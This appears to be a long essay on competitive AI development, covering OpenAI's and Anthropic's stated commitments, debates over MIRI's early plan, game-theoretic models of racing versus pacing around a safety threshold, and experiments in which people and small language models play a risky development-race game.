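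It's also hard to tell when a project has a better-than-even chance of success in two years. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and a project nearing it may hide its progress. "Success" presumably means building AGI, so the condition concerns how close the competitor is to building it, not how safe the system would be. OpenAI also called the condition only typical, so meeting it wouldn't oblige OpenAI to do anything until the two sides had an agreement.

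The words "before we do" fit a competitor that is clearly ahead, but in the model, close races are the dangerous ones. With an enmity of 0.375, a leader that is ahead by 0.05 can afford a safety level of only 0.13, while one that is ahead by 0.375 can take every precaution without a promise from anyone. Two nearly level developers can each believe they are slightly ahead, and then neither has to step aside.

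OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause by late 2026. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for assistance, since former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as its main purpose, but the two companies compete for customers, staff and computing power. OpenAI could answer that no competitor has yet met the condition, but nobody outside the company can check that without a published estimate.

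It is less clear whether OpenAI has changed the promise. On 26 April 2026, the company published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides its work. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) compared this statement with the charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, because the new principles don't mention doing so. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, with the clause intact. Leaving the promise out of a new document doesn't cancel it, although a company that expected to keep such an important promise might have repeated it.

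Altman's new principles concern a different danger, which is that a few companies will hold all the power over superintelligence. He wants to put the technology in everyone's hands instead. Euronews reports that earlier that month he had written that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he doesn't offer a variety of competing providers as the alternative. He talks about giving users access. OpenAI could give everyone access and still want to be the company that provides it, so this principle gives it no more reason to welcome a competitor's success.

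Developers that trust each other's engineering can still race because they fear what a rival would do with the power. An aligned system does what its owner wants, and a rival may want something terrible. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander doubts that this should worry people much if AI transforms the world and stays aligned. He argues that China's government put Uighurs in camps because it feared a revolt, and that a ruler who controlled such a technology would have no revolt to fear. That seems too hopeful, because rulers have also persecuted people who were no threat to them. But if Alexander is even partly right, developers should worry more about whether a competitor's system is aligned and less about who owns it.

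### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei was one of the critics at the 2013 meeting with MIRI. He doubted that an AI with parts nobody fully understands, such as neural networks, would necessarily be dangerous, and suggested that many badly designed systems would fail before they could do much harm. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky replied that working is necessary but not sufficient for an AI to be safe. If Amodei's view is correct, a careful company can use the same methods as everyone else and make them safer as it goes. Eight years later he co-founded Anthropic, which takes this approach.

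Dario Amodei and his co-founders had been at OpenAI, so Anthropic began with a disagreement among people who all said they wanted safe AGI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. This may be good advice for the people who leave, but leaving turned an argument inside one developer into a competition between two.

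Anthropic's cooperative aim was to do safety research and let others benefit from it. It believed that some of this research needs frontier models, so it had to keep up with the leading developers. In its March 2023 statement of core views, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

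Anthropic's delay is fairly good evidence that it was willing to give up a lead, since a company that cared only about winning would have released the first popular chatbot if it could. But its competitors' progress influenced when it released the model, and it didn't wait to finish a particular piece of safety work. Anthropic could reasonably say that holding back had stopped doing any good once similar systems were available.

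Anthropic's broader defence is that it can start a "race to the top," in which developers compete to be the most responsible. In the process Amodei described to Fridman, Anthropic adopts a good practice, such as interpretability research, and gains an advantage because people want to work for a company that does it. Other companies copy the practice so as not to look worse. Anthropic then loses its advantage, but everyone behaves better than before.

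Anthropic's race to the top uses rivalry to spread precautions, which the Armstrong model doesn't allow for. It is also partly cooperative, because Anthropic wants its competitors to catch up in safety. But the company can set an example only if others regard it as a serious competitor, so it must take part in the ordinary race by building models about as strong as theirs.

The example with two developers gives a rough idea of how much a new entrant could reduce safety. Suppose a careful newcomer takes second place, halfway between the leader and the follower. The leader's margin falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and if everyone is as distrustful as before, its safety level falls from 0.53 to 0.27. To restore the earlier safety level, the newcomer's influence would have to raise the chance that developers give each other from 0.5 to 0.65. Making full precautions feasible would require raising it to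 0.72. That may be possible, especially if the newcomer publishes methods that make everyone's systems safer, but it is a large improvement to expect from a good example.

Some evidence suggests that developers copy each other's precautions. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example can't fully explain the later policies, because the British government had asked leading companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023. A policy is also easier to copy than to follow when it becomes expensive, and in February 2026 Anthropic itself weakened its promise to pause. If developers copy precautions to avoid looking worse than their competitors, they may also relax them when competitors do, to avoid falling behind.

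A related argument is that careful developers should stay at the front because someone worse would take their place if they left. Grace includes it among Alexander's reasons for disliking a slowdown. On this account, criticism of AI companies would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, and the reckless ones would get there first. This is a good reason not to single out careful companies for criticism, but it doesn't show that another careful company should join the race, since the reckless ones will respond to it as they would to any competitor.

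### Dai's case against racing for safety

Dai thinks this kind of reasoning was wrong from the start. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* concerns MIRI's plan from about 2013. Dai imagines that the main defense of the plan today would be that nobody knew then how hard alignment was, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment was easy. He replies that there were already good enough arguments against the plan, and that most of them hold even if alignment is easy.

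1. MIRI was relying on its own metaethics, meaning its own theory of what makes anything good or bad, in a field where new theories are nearly always controversial.
2. A small team couldn't have found every hidden safety problem in time. If it launched the AI anyway, it would be reckless, and if it was too careful to launch, the plan was pointless.
3. Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world.
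4. Most people wouldn't have trusted MIRI with that power if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

Dai had already raised the philosophical worry in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), where he judged that a friendly-AI team was very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to so many philosophical problems, and asked what could justify an exception. A comment on *What just happened* adds that the team might have had only one philosopher. Dai had once asked Yudkowsky how the others would catch that person's mistakes. He would accept scrutiny by thousands of first-rate researchers over years or decades, as happens when the US standards agency NIST chooses an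 encryption method in public.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote the fullest reply because he felt someone should argue the other side. He called it about 75 percent his honest opinion and 25 percent devil's advocacy. He accepted that the first four problems were serious but thought there was basically no hope of avoiding them. Even if governments built superintelligence together in a large public laboratory, he argued, the project would still rest on doubtful metaethics, miss hidden dangers and put a few people in a position to seize power. He expected it to turn out no better than MIRI's project, and probably much worse. As he understood it, MIRI had always considered its own plan very bad and every other plan worse, so listing the plan's faults couldn't refute MIRI's position.

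Byrnes' reply depends on his belief that somebody will build superintelligence fairly soon whatever anyone does. He thinks it will need ideas more than computing power, and people are already developing the ideas. If he is right, governments have little to control and can delay it only for a while. But today's frontier systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips. If that remains true, a long delay is more realistic than Byrnes allows, and he has to include that option when he compares bad plans.

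As an alternative, Dai had suggested using cloning or embryo selection to raise many more exceptionally intelligent people, and trying to delay AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes objected that today's geniuses have done more to advance unfriendly AI than friendly AI. More of them would probably speed up both, and the world would reach the same outcome sooner. This is the spillover problem again, with people in place of research results. The objection doesn't count against Dai's proposal to delay AI.

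Anthropic argues that a careful developer at the front improves the habits of the rest. Nobody in the discussion defended MIRI this way, and the argument hardly suits a closed team, since others can't copy precautions they don't know about. Anthropic's strategy answers part of Dai's complaint about secrecy, but it makes the complaint about drawing others into the race more pressing, because a visible and successful company attracts more imitators than a small institute does.

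MIRI may not have drawn anyone into the race. Dai pointed out that Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that DeepMind's founders later met the investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky. Byrnes answered that giving talks and making introductions is different from trying to build a friendly AI. He doubted that Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to build nothing powerful. Byrnes thought that publicising the dangers of AI probably did bring AGI closer, but in 2004 Dai himself had recommended publicising them.

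Altman's email supports Byrnes on this point, since Altman wanted someone to beat Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. But it also supports Dai's more general worry. Yudkowsky may have helped DeepMind get started without meaning to create a competitor. OpenAI's founders then distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to work with people they trusted more. Although each group could honestly say that it wanted AGI to go well, every new company gave the others another competitor.

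## Two developers and a moving safety threshold

Competitors that fear the same disaster may hold each other back, even though more competitors usually mean more pressure to hurry. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. In their model, the firms can speed up, slow down and react to each other for as long as they survive. The earlier model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman can't be used to answer this question, because each team chooses its precautions once and never sees how the others respond.

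### How the model works

1. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability grows at that speed, and development costs nothing.
2. The safety threshold is the capability level that current safety knowledge can handle without risk of disaster. It rises at a steady rate g, which is between 0 and 1, so a racing firm always outruns it in the end.
3. There is no risk while the more capable of the two systems is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at some rate, called the hazard. A hazard of 0.3 means a 26 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time.
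4. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.
5. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

If a firm pauses with a system above the threshold, the system stays dangerous until safety knowledge catches up with it. In this model, pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, so a pacing firm still makes progress. If g is 0.8, it develops at four fifths of full speed.

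An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. Fudenberg and Koh mostly study Markov perfect equilibria, which add two conditions. Each plan must depend only on the present position (the two capabilities and the threshold). Each plan must also be the firm's best choice from every position, including those the firms never expect to reach. A firm therefore can't rely on a threat that it wouldn't want to carry out.

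They compare two pairs of plans. Under the racing plans, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing plans, firms that are level move along the threshold together. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader normally waits for it. Racing to catch up is harmless here because only the leading system creates risk.

### When firms race and when they pace

The main theorem uses an "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as profitable as it is under the real pattern of risk. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals that hazard.

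| Effective hazard | Racing plans | Pacing plans |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | An equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

Both cutoffs come from comparing growth rates. If both firms race under a constant hazard λ, each firm's profit grows at α − β, but the risk of losing everything reduces the growth of expected profit to α − β − λ. If both pace, profit grows at g(α − β) without risk. Pacing together is therefore better when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

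To find the upper cutoff, suppose one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, its profit grows at gα − β while its lead lasts. If it races, its expected profit grows at α − β − λ. The leader therefore does better by slowing down, even if its rival doesn't, when λ is above (1 − g)α.

The following numbers use α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.3. The last three columns show a firm's future profits as a multiple of its current profit, discounted at a rate of 3 per unit of time, as in Fudenberg and Koh's examples. The last column assumes that the rival never catches up.

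| Safety speed g | Cutoffs | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.417 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.476 | 0.435 | 0.455 |

When g is 0.5, the hazard is below both cutoffs, so racing is the only equilibrium. Both firms prefer it, even though racing forever is certain to end in disaster. At 0.8, both firms would rather pace together, but a leader whose rival always races does better to race too. At 0.9, a leader would slow down even against such a rival, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. The hazard is the same in every row, but faster safety progress makes the race easier to end because firms that pace give up less speed, half in the first row and only a tenth in the last.

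In the high-hazard case, the theorem rules out always racing, but not every plan under which firms sometimes exceed the threshold. This is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that only pacing survives. The theorem also depends on requiring plans to make sense from every position. If two firms are exactly level and one is certain to race, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, since the racer's system will be the dangerous one. Always racing fails this requirement only because a firm that found itself ahead would want to slow down.

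A late start can also rule out pacing. With g at 0.8 in the example, two level firms won't return to the threshold if they have raced past it for more than about 0.17 units of time, because waiting for safety knowledge to catch up would be less profitable than racing on. With g at 0.9, the limit is about 0.75 units.

### What the middle band says about rivalry

Between the cutoffs, the two firms are in a stag hunt. A firm that slows from full speed to g loses (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β because the rival does it less damage. The distance between the cutoffs is also (1 − g)β.

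When g is 0.8, a firm that slows down alone loses 0.4 and removes a hazard of 0.3, so slowing down isn't worthwhile. If its rival also slows down, the firm's loss falls to 0.2, and slowing down becomes worthwhile. When g is 0.5, the firm loses 1 alone and 0.5 if its rival also slows down, so even a reliable promise from the rival wouldn't be enough.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader starts on the threshold with a small lead. Its payoff is 0.345 if it races immediately and 0.340 if it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing. By the same formulas, and with the same technology and danger, its payoff would be 0.370 if the rival instead joined it on the threshold.

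As β goes to zero, the refund and the band both disappear. A firm that would slow down together with its rival would then also slow down alone. This is the clearest way the model separates rivalry from speed. Above the upper cutoff, fear of disaster is enough to slow a leader down. In the band, the firms go fast only because each expects the other to. Below the lower cutoff, they want the speed for its own sake, and an agreement between them wouldn't help.

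But reducing β doesn't necessarily make firms more careful. It raises the lower cutoff and leaves the upper one unchanged. With α at 2, g at 0.8 and β at zero, both cutoffs are 0.4, so two firms facing a hazard of 0.3 would race willingly. Because they no longer harm each other by racing, they have less to gain from a truce.

Whether a lone developer would race or pace in the band depends on why progress raises profit. Suppose half of α comes from customers taken from the rival. Without a rival, α would be 1, and the developer would pace at any hazard above 0.2. If all of α comes from making a more useful product, α would still be 2 without a rival, and the developer would race at a hazard of 0.3. The single-developer pace could therefore be 0.8 or 1 for firms with the same profits today, and an outsider would need to know where their customers came from to tell which.

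### How firms could keep each other to the pace

The plans so far do not depend on what rivals have done in the past. Fudenberg and Koh also consider plans that do, which allows a "grim trigger" in which both firms pace until either one departs from the pace, and then both race forever. The threat is believable in the middle band because a firm's best response to a racing rival there is to race. For a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the firms can keep to the pace permanently if and only if each prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing.

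In the model, both firms know precisely where the threshold is. Real developers would disagree about what safety knowledge can handle, so one might exceed the threshold by accident or appear to have done so. The grim trigger would then start a permanent race, which would be a terrible response to a measurement error. A more forgiving rule would reduce this risk but give firms more room to cheat.

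With memory, firms in the middle band can also cooperate in a way that exposes everyone else to a disaster. If a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough to outweigh both discounting and danger (α > r + λ, where r is the discount rate), they can take turns racing above the threshold, with one waiting while the other races. Each earns strictly more than it would from pacing.

### Two ways to make AI safer

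Safety research can raise the threshold faster (a higher g), which favours pacing, or make a system above the threshold less likely to cause a disaster (a lower hazard), which favours racing. Suppose g is 0.8 and two firms are pacing at a hazard of 0.3. Researchers then invent an emergency shutdown that halves the hazard to 0.15. That is below the lower cutoff of 0.2, so the firms start racing, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 14 percent per unit of time. If the firms had already been racing, the same invention would have made everyone safer.

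Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar conclusion about states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, each state decides whether to deploy a powerful technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. When states aren't yet using the riskiest versions, making those versions safer lowers the overall risk less than expected, or even raises it, because states become more willing to use them.

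For example, a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon with a 5 percent risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 40 percent risk, and it will accept up to 30 percentage points of added risk for the extra power. It chooses the cautious version because the powerful one adds 35 points. If safety research cuts the powerful version's risk to 30 percent, that version adds only 25 points, so the state switches to it and the risk of disaster rises from 5 percent to 30 percent.

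The two models differ on whether a follower adds danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it adds none, however fast it goes. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind gambles on a technology it doesn't understand if the states are very hostile to each other and it is close enough to have a chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up. If hostility is only moderate, or the follower is too weak to win by gambling, it holds back until it is level, so catching up makes it dangerous.

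Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms face the same safety threshold. This seems a real gap in their model, because a less capable developer with poor safeguards could cause a disaster with a system that the leader would handle safely. Telling the leader to wait while the follower races would then be much worse advice.

Fudenberg and Koh also warn that if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, instead of jumping to a fixed level, even safety progress close to the maximum speed of development doesn't remove the racing equilibrium. Suppose the hazard is 3 times the distance, with the same α, β and discount rate as before.

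| Safety speed g | Effective hazard | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.01 and 0.02 |

The effective hazard stays between the cutoffs throughout. With faster safety progress, firms give up less by pacing, but racing firms also pull away from the threshold more slowly and so face less danger. The two effects nearly cancel. The warning doesn't apply to every technology. With these values of α, β and the discount rate, racing remains an equilibrium at every g only if the hazard is no more than 4 times the distance. For a more dangerous technology, fast enough safety progress ends racing.

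### Hidden models

Developers usually have models that outsiders haven't seen. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a firm keeps a new model secret for a fixed time, the lag, before deploying it. Until then, the rival doesn't know about the model, and the model doesn't affect profit or risk. A firm can therefore promise to pace and secretly race for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close, because both are now at full speed.

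With g at 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the hazard as follows.

| Hazard | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 or more | Any length |

Hidden progress matters most when danger is moderate. If the hazard is below 0.2, the firms won't pace even if they can fully see each other's progress. If it is 0.4 or more, a firm that races secretly risks more than it gains, so the firms pace even without monitoring. Between these values, a shorter lag can make pacing possible, and a firm may benefit from a binding commitment to reveal its progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company could provide this commitment, an idea that also appears in real pacing proposals.

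The weak point is the assumption that a secret model is harmless until its developer deploys it. If an undeployed model can cause a disaster, for example because the firm's own staff use it to write software, a firm that cheats faces the danger before it earns anything from the model. That would make cheating less attractive to a firm that understood the danger, but a disaster could also come from a system that no outsider knew existed.

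### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin*, the other 2026 paper by the same economists, treats stopping differently. A firm that stops can never restart, and risk comes only from developing new technology, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Firms in this model choose only how far to go, not their pace.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the final technology lies between two limits. The lower limit is the point where a monopolist would stop. The upper limit is the point where even a firm that wrongly believed its rival was about to stop would see no profit in continuing. With the same kind of profit function as in the later paper, the limits coincide, and competition takes the firms no further than a monopolist with the same α would go. Both firms would still have preferred to stop sooner. For example, if α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and the hazard rises as the technology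 advances, they stop when the technology reaches 0.5 but would have done best to stop together at 0.25.

The two developers can't agree on the earlier date because the one that stops first can't punish the other for continuing. In the later model, a developer can return to full speed, and that threat makes pacing possible in the middle band. Developers may therefore find it easier to agree on a reversible pause than on a permanent halt.

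Fudenberg and Koh then let news of a stop arrive after a random delay. In their numerical example, both firms may race forever if the average delay is more than 15 units of time. But the hazard in this example is 1, so a race would last only one unit on average before disaster. A delay of 15 units is therefore almost the same as no monitoring, so two firms that trust each other to be rational need very little monitoring.

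Trust is a harder problem. If each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and believes an irrational rival will never stop, faster news can make things worse before it makes them better.

| Average delay before news of a stop | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 units | Stop together on an agreed date, or race forever |
| Between 0.56 and 2.3 units | Only race forever |
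| Less than 0.56 units | Stop first, expecting a rational rival to follow soon |

When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, waiting for proof means facing the danger for a long time, so a firm may as well stop on the agreed date. As news gets faster, waiting prolongs the danger less. Each firm would then rather see the other stop first, and the agreement fails. When news is very fast, a firm that stops first soon sees how its rival responds, so stopping first is worth the risk.

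In the later model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. The earlier model differs, probably because stopping there is permanent. A firm that stops when its rival is fanatical loses its position for good, while a firm that only slows down can speed up again when it discovers its mistake.

### Whose safety progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety progress comes from outside the two firms. Neither can do alignment research, so Kosoy's race would appear in the model only as someone raising g.

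Even so, if the two firms in the model are pacing and g rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the value of each firm's future profits goes up by about 5 percent, whichever firm did the research. A firm would therefore welcome its rival's success in alignment while still losing money from its rival's success in capabilities, so the same two firms can be in a cooperative race and an adversarial one at once.

Each firm would prefer the other to pay for alignment research, so they may do too little of it. The research also becomes another way to compete unless it raises the safety threshold for both firms. A firm that keeps an alignment method secret raises only its own threshold and can then safely go faster than its rival.

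The model also leaves out spillover. Suppose researchers raise g from 0.5 to 0.8, and each unit of extra safety progress adds s units to the firms' top speed. The gap between racing and pacing is then 0.2 + 0.3s, which replaces 1 − g in both cutoffs.

| Spillover s | Gap between racing and pacing | Cutoffs | Result at a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
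| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.7 | Racing only |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing only |

Any spillover above a third prevents pacing in this example. The researchers raised the safe speed by 60 percent, but they also made racing more tempting. With a spillover of 1, the cutoffs return to their original values.

### Other assumptions

Two firms are easier to analyze than the several that now build frontier systems. Fudenberg and Koh note that the upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of firms, as long as each sees the others stop. The effect of more firms on pacing is less clear. If a third firm reduced the others' profits as much as the second does, a firm that slowed down along with both rivals would recover profits lost to two rivals instead of one. In the example, the lower cutoff would fall to zero, so all three would prefer pacing at any hazard. The upper cutoff wouldn't move,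 so the middle band would be wider, and each firm would have to rely on two others to slow down instead of one.

The model assumes that a disaster ends both firms' profits, and it counts no other losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. This matters most below the lower cutoff, where both firms willingly race toward a disaster that the public would pay a great deal to avoid. But the assumption also gives both firms the same reason to fear a disaster. In practice, a firm close to bankruptcy has few future profits to lose, and a firm that expects to survive the disaster has less reason to prevent it.

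Carlsmith's warning about a side that doesn't believe in the danger applies here too. With g at 0.8, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.15 will race even if it trusts its rival completely. More monitoring wouldn't help, because neither firm is hiding anything.

Because profit grows exponentially, the numbers can't be taken too literally. The value of future profits is finite only if firms discount the future faster than their profits grow when both race. With a discount rate of 3, if a unit of time is one year, a firm values a dollar of profit next year at five cents today. If a unit is 30 years, firms discount at a more ordinary 10 percent a year, but a firm's own progress at full speed then raises its profit by only about 7 percent a year. Neither case resembles a frontier developer. When the hazard is constant, though, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate, so the order of the three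 ranges is more reliable than any particular payoff or lag.

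## What people and language models do in experimental development races

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models know the value of each choice and always pick the best one. Real people may race when it isn't in their interest, or hold back when it is. Two studies published in the summer of 2026 looked at how people, and then language models, play a simple game about developing a risky technology.

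### The race game

The game comes from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*. Two companies develop a technology over a series of rounds, and in each round both choose between safe and unsafe work at the same moment. Safe work moves a company forward by one step and costs it 1 unit. Unsafe work costs nothing and moves it forward by 1.5 steps. The companies also share a market worth 4 units a round in proportion to their speed, which gives these payoffs:

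| | Other company works safely | Other company works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for working safely | 1 | 0.6 |
| Payoff for working unsafely | 2.4 | 2 |

A safe company facing an unsafe one gets 1/2.5 of the market, or 1.6 units, and pays 1 unit for its precautions. A company earns 1.4 units more per round by working unsafely, whatever the other company does. The company that finishes first also wins a large prize. But each unsafe round raises a company's chance of a setback that destroys everything it has earned.

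Han and colleagues worked out which behaviour spreads when companies tend to copy more successful ones. If the prize is large and near, the answer depends on p, the chance of a setback for a company that always works unsafely. If winning alone at the safe speed is worth 1, two safe companies tie and get 0.5 each. Two unsafe companies also tie but finish 1.5 times as fast, so each can expect 0.75 × (1 − p). An unsafe company racing a safe one can expect 1.5 × (1 − p), and the safe one gets nothing.

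When p is above 33 percent, two companies therefore do better if both are safe. But a company that thinks its opponent is as likely to be unsafe as safe expects only 0.25 from safe work and 1.125 × (1 − p) from unsafe work, so it prefers safe work only when p is above 78 percent. Han and colleagues find that safe behaviour spreads above this second limit. Between the two limits, unsafe work spreads even though everyone would do better if all were safe. The upper limit rises when more companies join the race, because there is a greater chance that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

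In the same model, a company with no rival gets 1 from safe work and 1.5 × (1 − p) from unsafe work, so it works unsafely only if the risk, p, is below 33 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, it would work safely alone but unsafely against a rival, so competition causes the unsafe work. Below 33 percent, speed is worth the risk to the company even without a rival. This calculation leaves out any harm to the public.

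### The experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and 340 finished. The average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African. Everyone who finished received £2 and a bonus of up to £5.

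1. Each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This measured their willingness to take risks.
2. The software matched them in pairs of strangers. Each played a company in a race for technological supremacy.
3. In every round both chose safe or unsafe work, with the steps and payoffs given above. They could see each other's past choices, progress and risk.
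4. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The average race lasted 9.6 rounds.
5. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, each got 50.
6. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had worked unsafely. The loser faced no such risk.

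The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had worked unsafely in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. Players who never change their behaviour earn the following average points.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
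| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between playing safe and unsafe is a stag hunt.

Players can change their choices from round to round, which makes mutual safety fragile. Someone who works unsafely once and safely afterwards beats an always-safe opponent by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that one unsafe round raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to 103. Almost all of the gain comes from taking the opponent's half of the prize.

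Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected the choice of gamble to predict unsafe work. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe work 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk, and bolder gamblers were no more likely to choose it.

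The researchers added the 10 percent condition later, after seeing that behaviour didn't match their original model. Participants in this condition chose unsafe work 64 percent of the time, which was significantly more often than in the other two conditions in a simple comparison. But the groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent condition and 23 percent in the 60 percent condition. The difference in unsafe choices is no longer significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble.

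### How players responded to each other

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. Their findings on early choices, opponents and falling behind are therefore exploratory. They can suggest what to test next, but with so many possible patterns, some will appear by chance.

This table gives the associations from the fullest model. The third column shows how each would change a player's chance of choosing unsafe work if that chance were otherwise even.

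| Circumstance | Odds of an unsafe choice | 50% becomes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent worked unsafely in the last round | × 1.8 | 65% | 0.002 |
| Player is one step further behind | × 1.3 | 57% | 0.048 |
| Player worked unsafely in round 1 | × 1.2 | 55% | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The opponent's behaviour has the clearest effect on participants' choices. Unsafe work earns an extra 1.4 points in the next round whether the opponent is safe or unsafe, so a difference in payoff doesn't explain the effect. Participants may have expected an unsafe opponent to be unsafe again, wanted to retaliate, or copied what they saw.

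The evidence that falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is linked to unsafe work is weaker. The figure in the table applies only when both players had just worked safely. Among players who had just worked unsafely, the association reverses, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to work unsafely again. If the statistical model leaves out the first-round choice, the p-value rises from 0.048 to 0.113, which most researchers wouldn't consider statistically significant.

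The opponent's effect also shrinks in the mixed model that Fernández Domingos and Han planned for testing the gambles. That model allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In it, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds by only 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057. Part of the stronger result may therefore reflect pairs that settled into unsafe work together, rather than players reacting to the last move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these figures as the causal effect of one round on the next.

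Even a firm result of this kind would be weak evidence about cooperative racing, because players in this game cannot race cooperatively. The winner of a nine-round race gets more than 100 points and the loser fewer than 20, so enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense is at least 0.8. The setback also affects only the winner, so a player's only reason to fear a careless opponent's success was losing the prize, whereas Kosoy is racing because a careless success could kill everyone.

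The abstract recommends that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but the study did not vary competitive pressure, since every participant had one opponent and the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han list this among the study's limitations.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. Most of the models were small and cheap. Each played about 30 two-company races against a copy of itself while a separate program kept score.

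Pham and colleagues report how often each of five of the language models worked unsafely at each level of risk, based on ten races per level. The table also includes results for the people in the July study and the prediction of an evolutionary model in which players copy successful strategies.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
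| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

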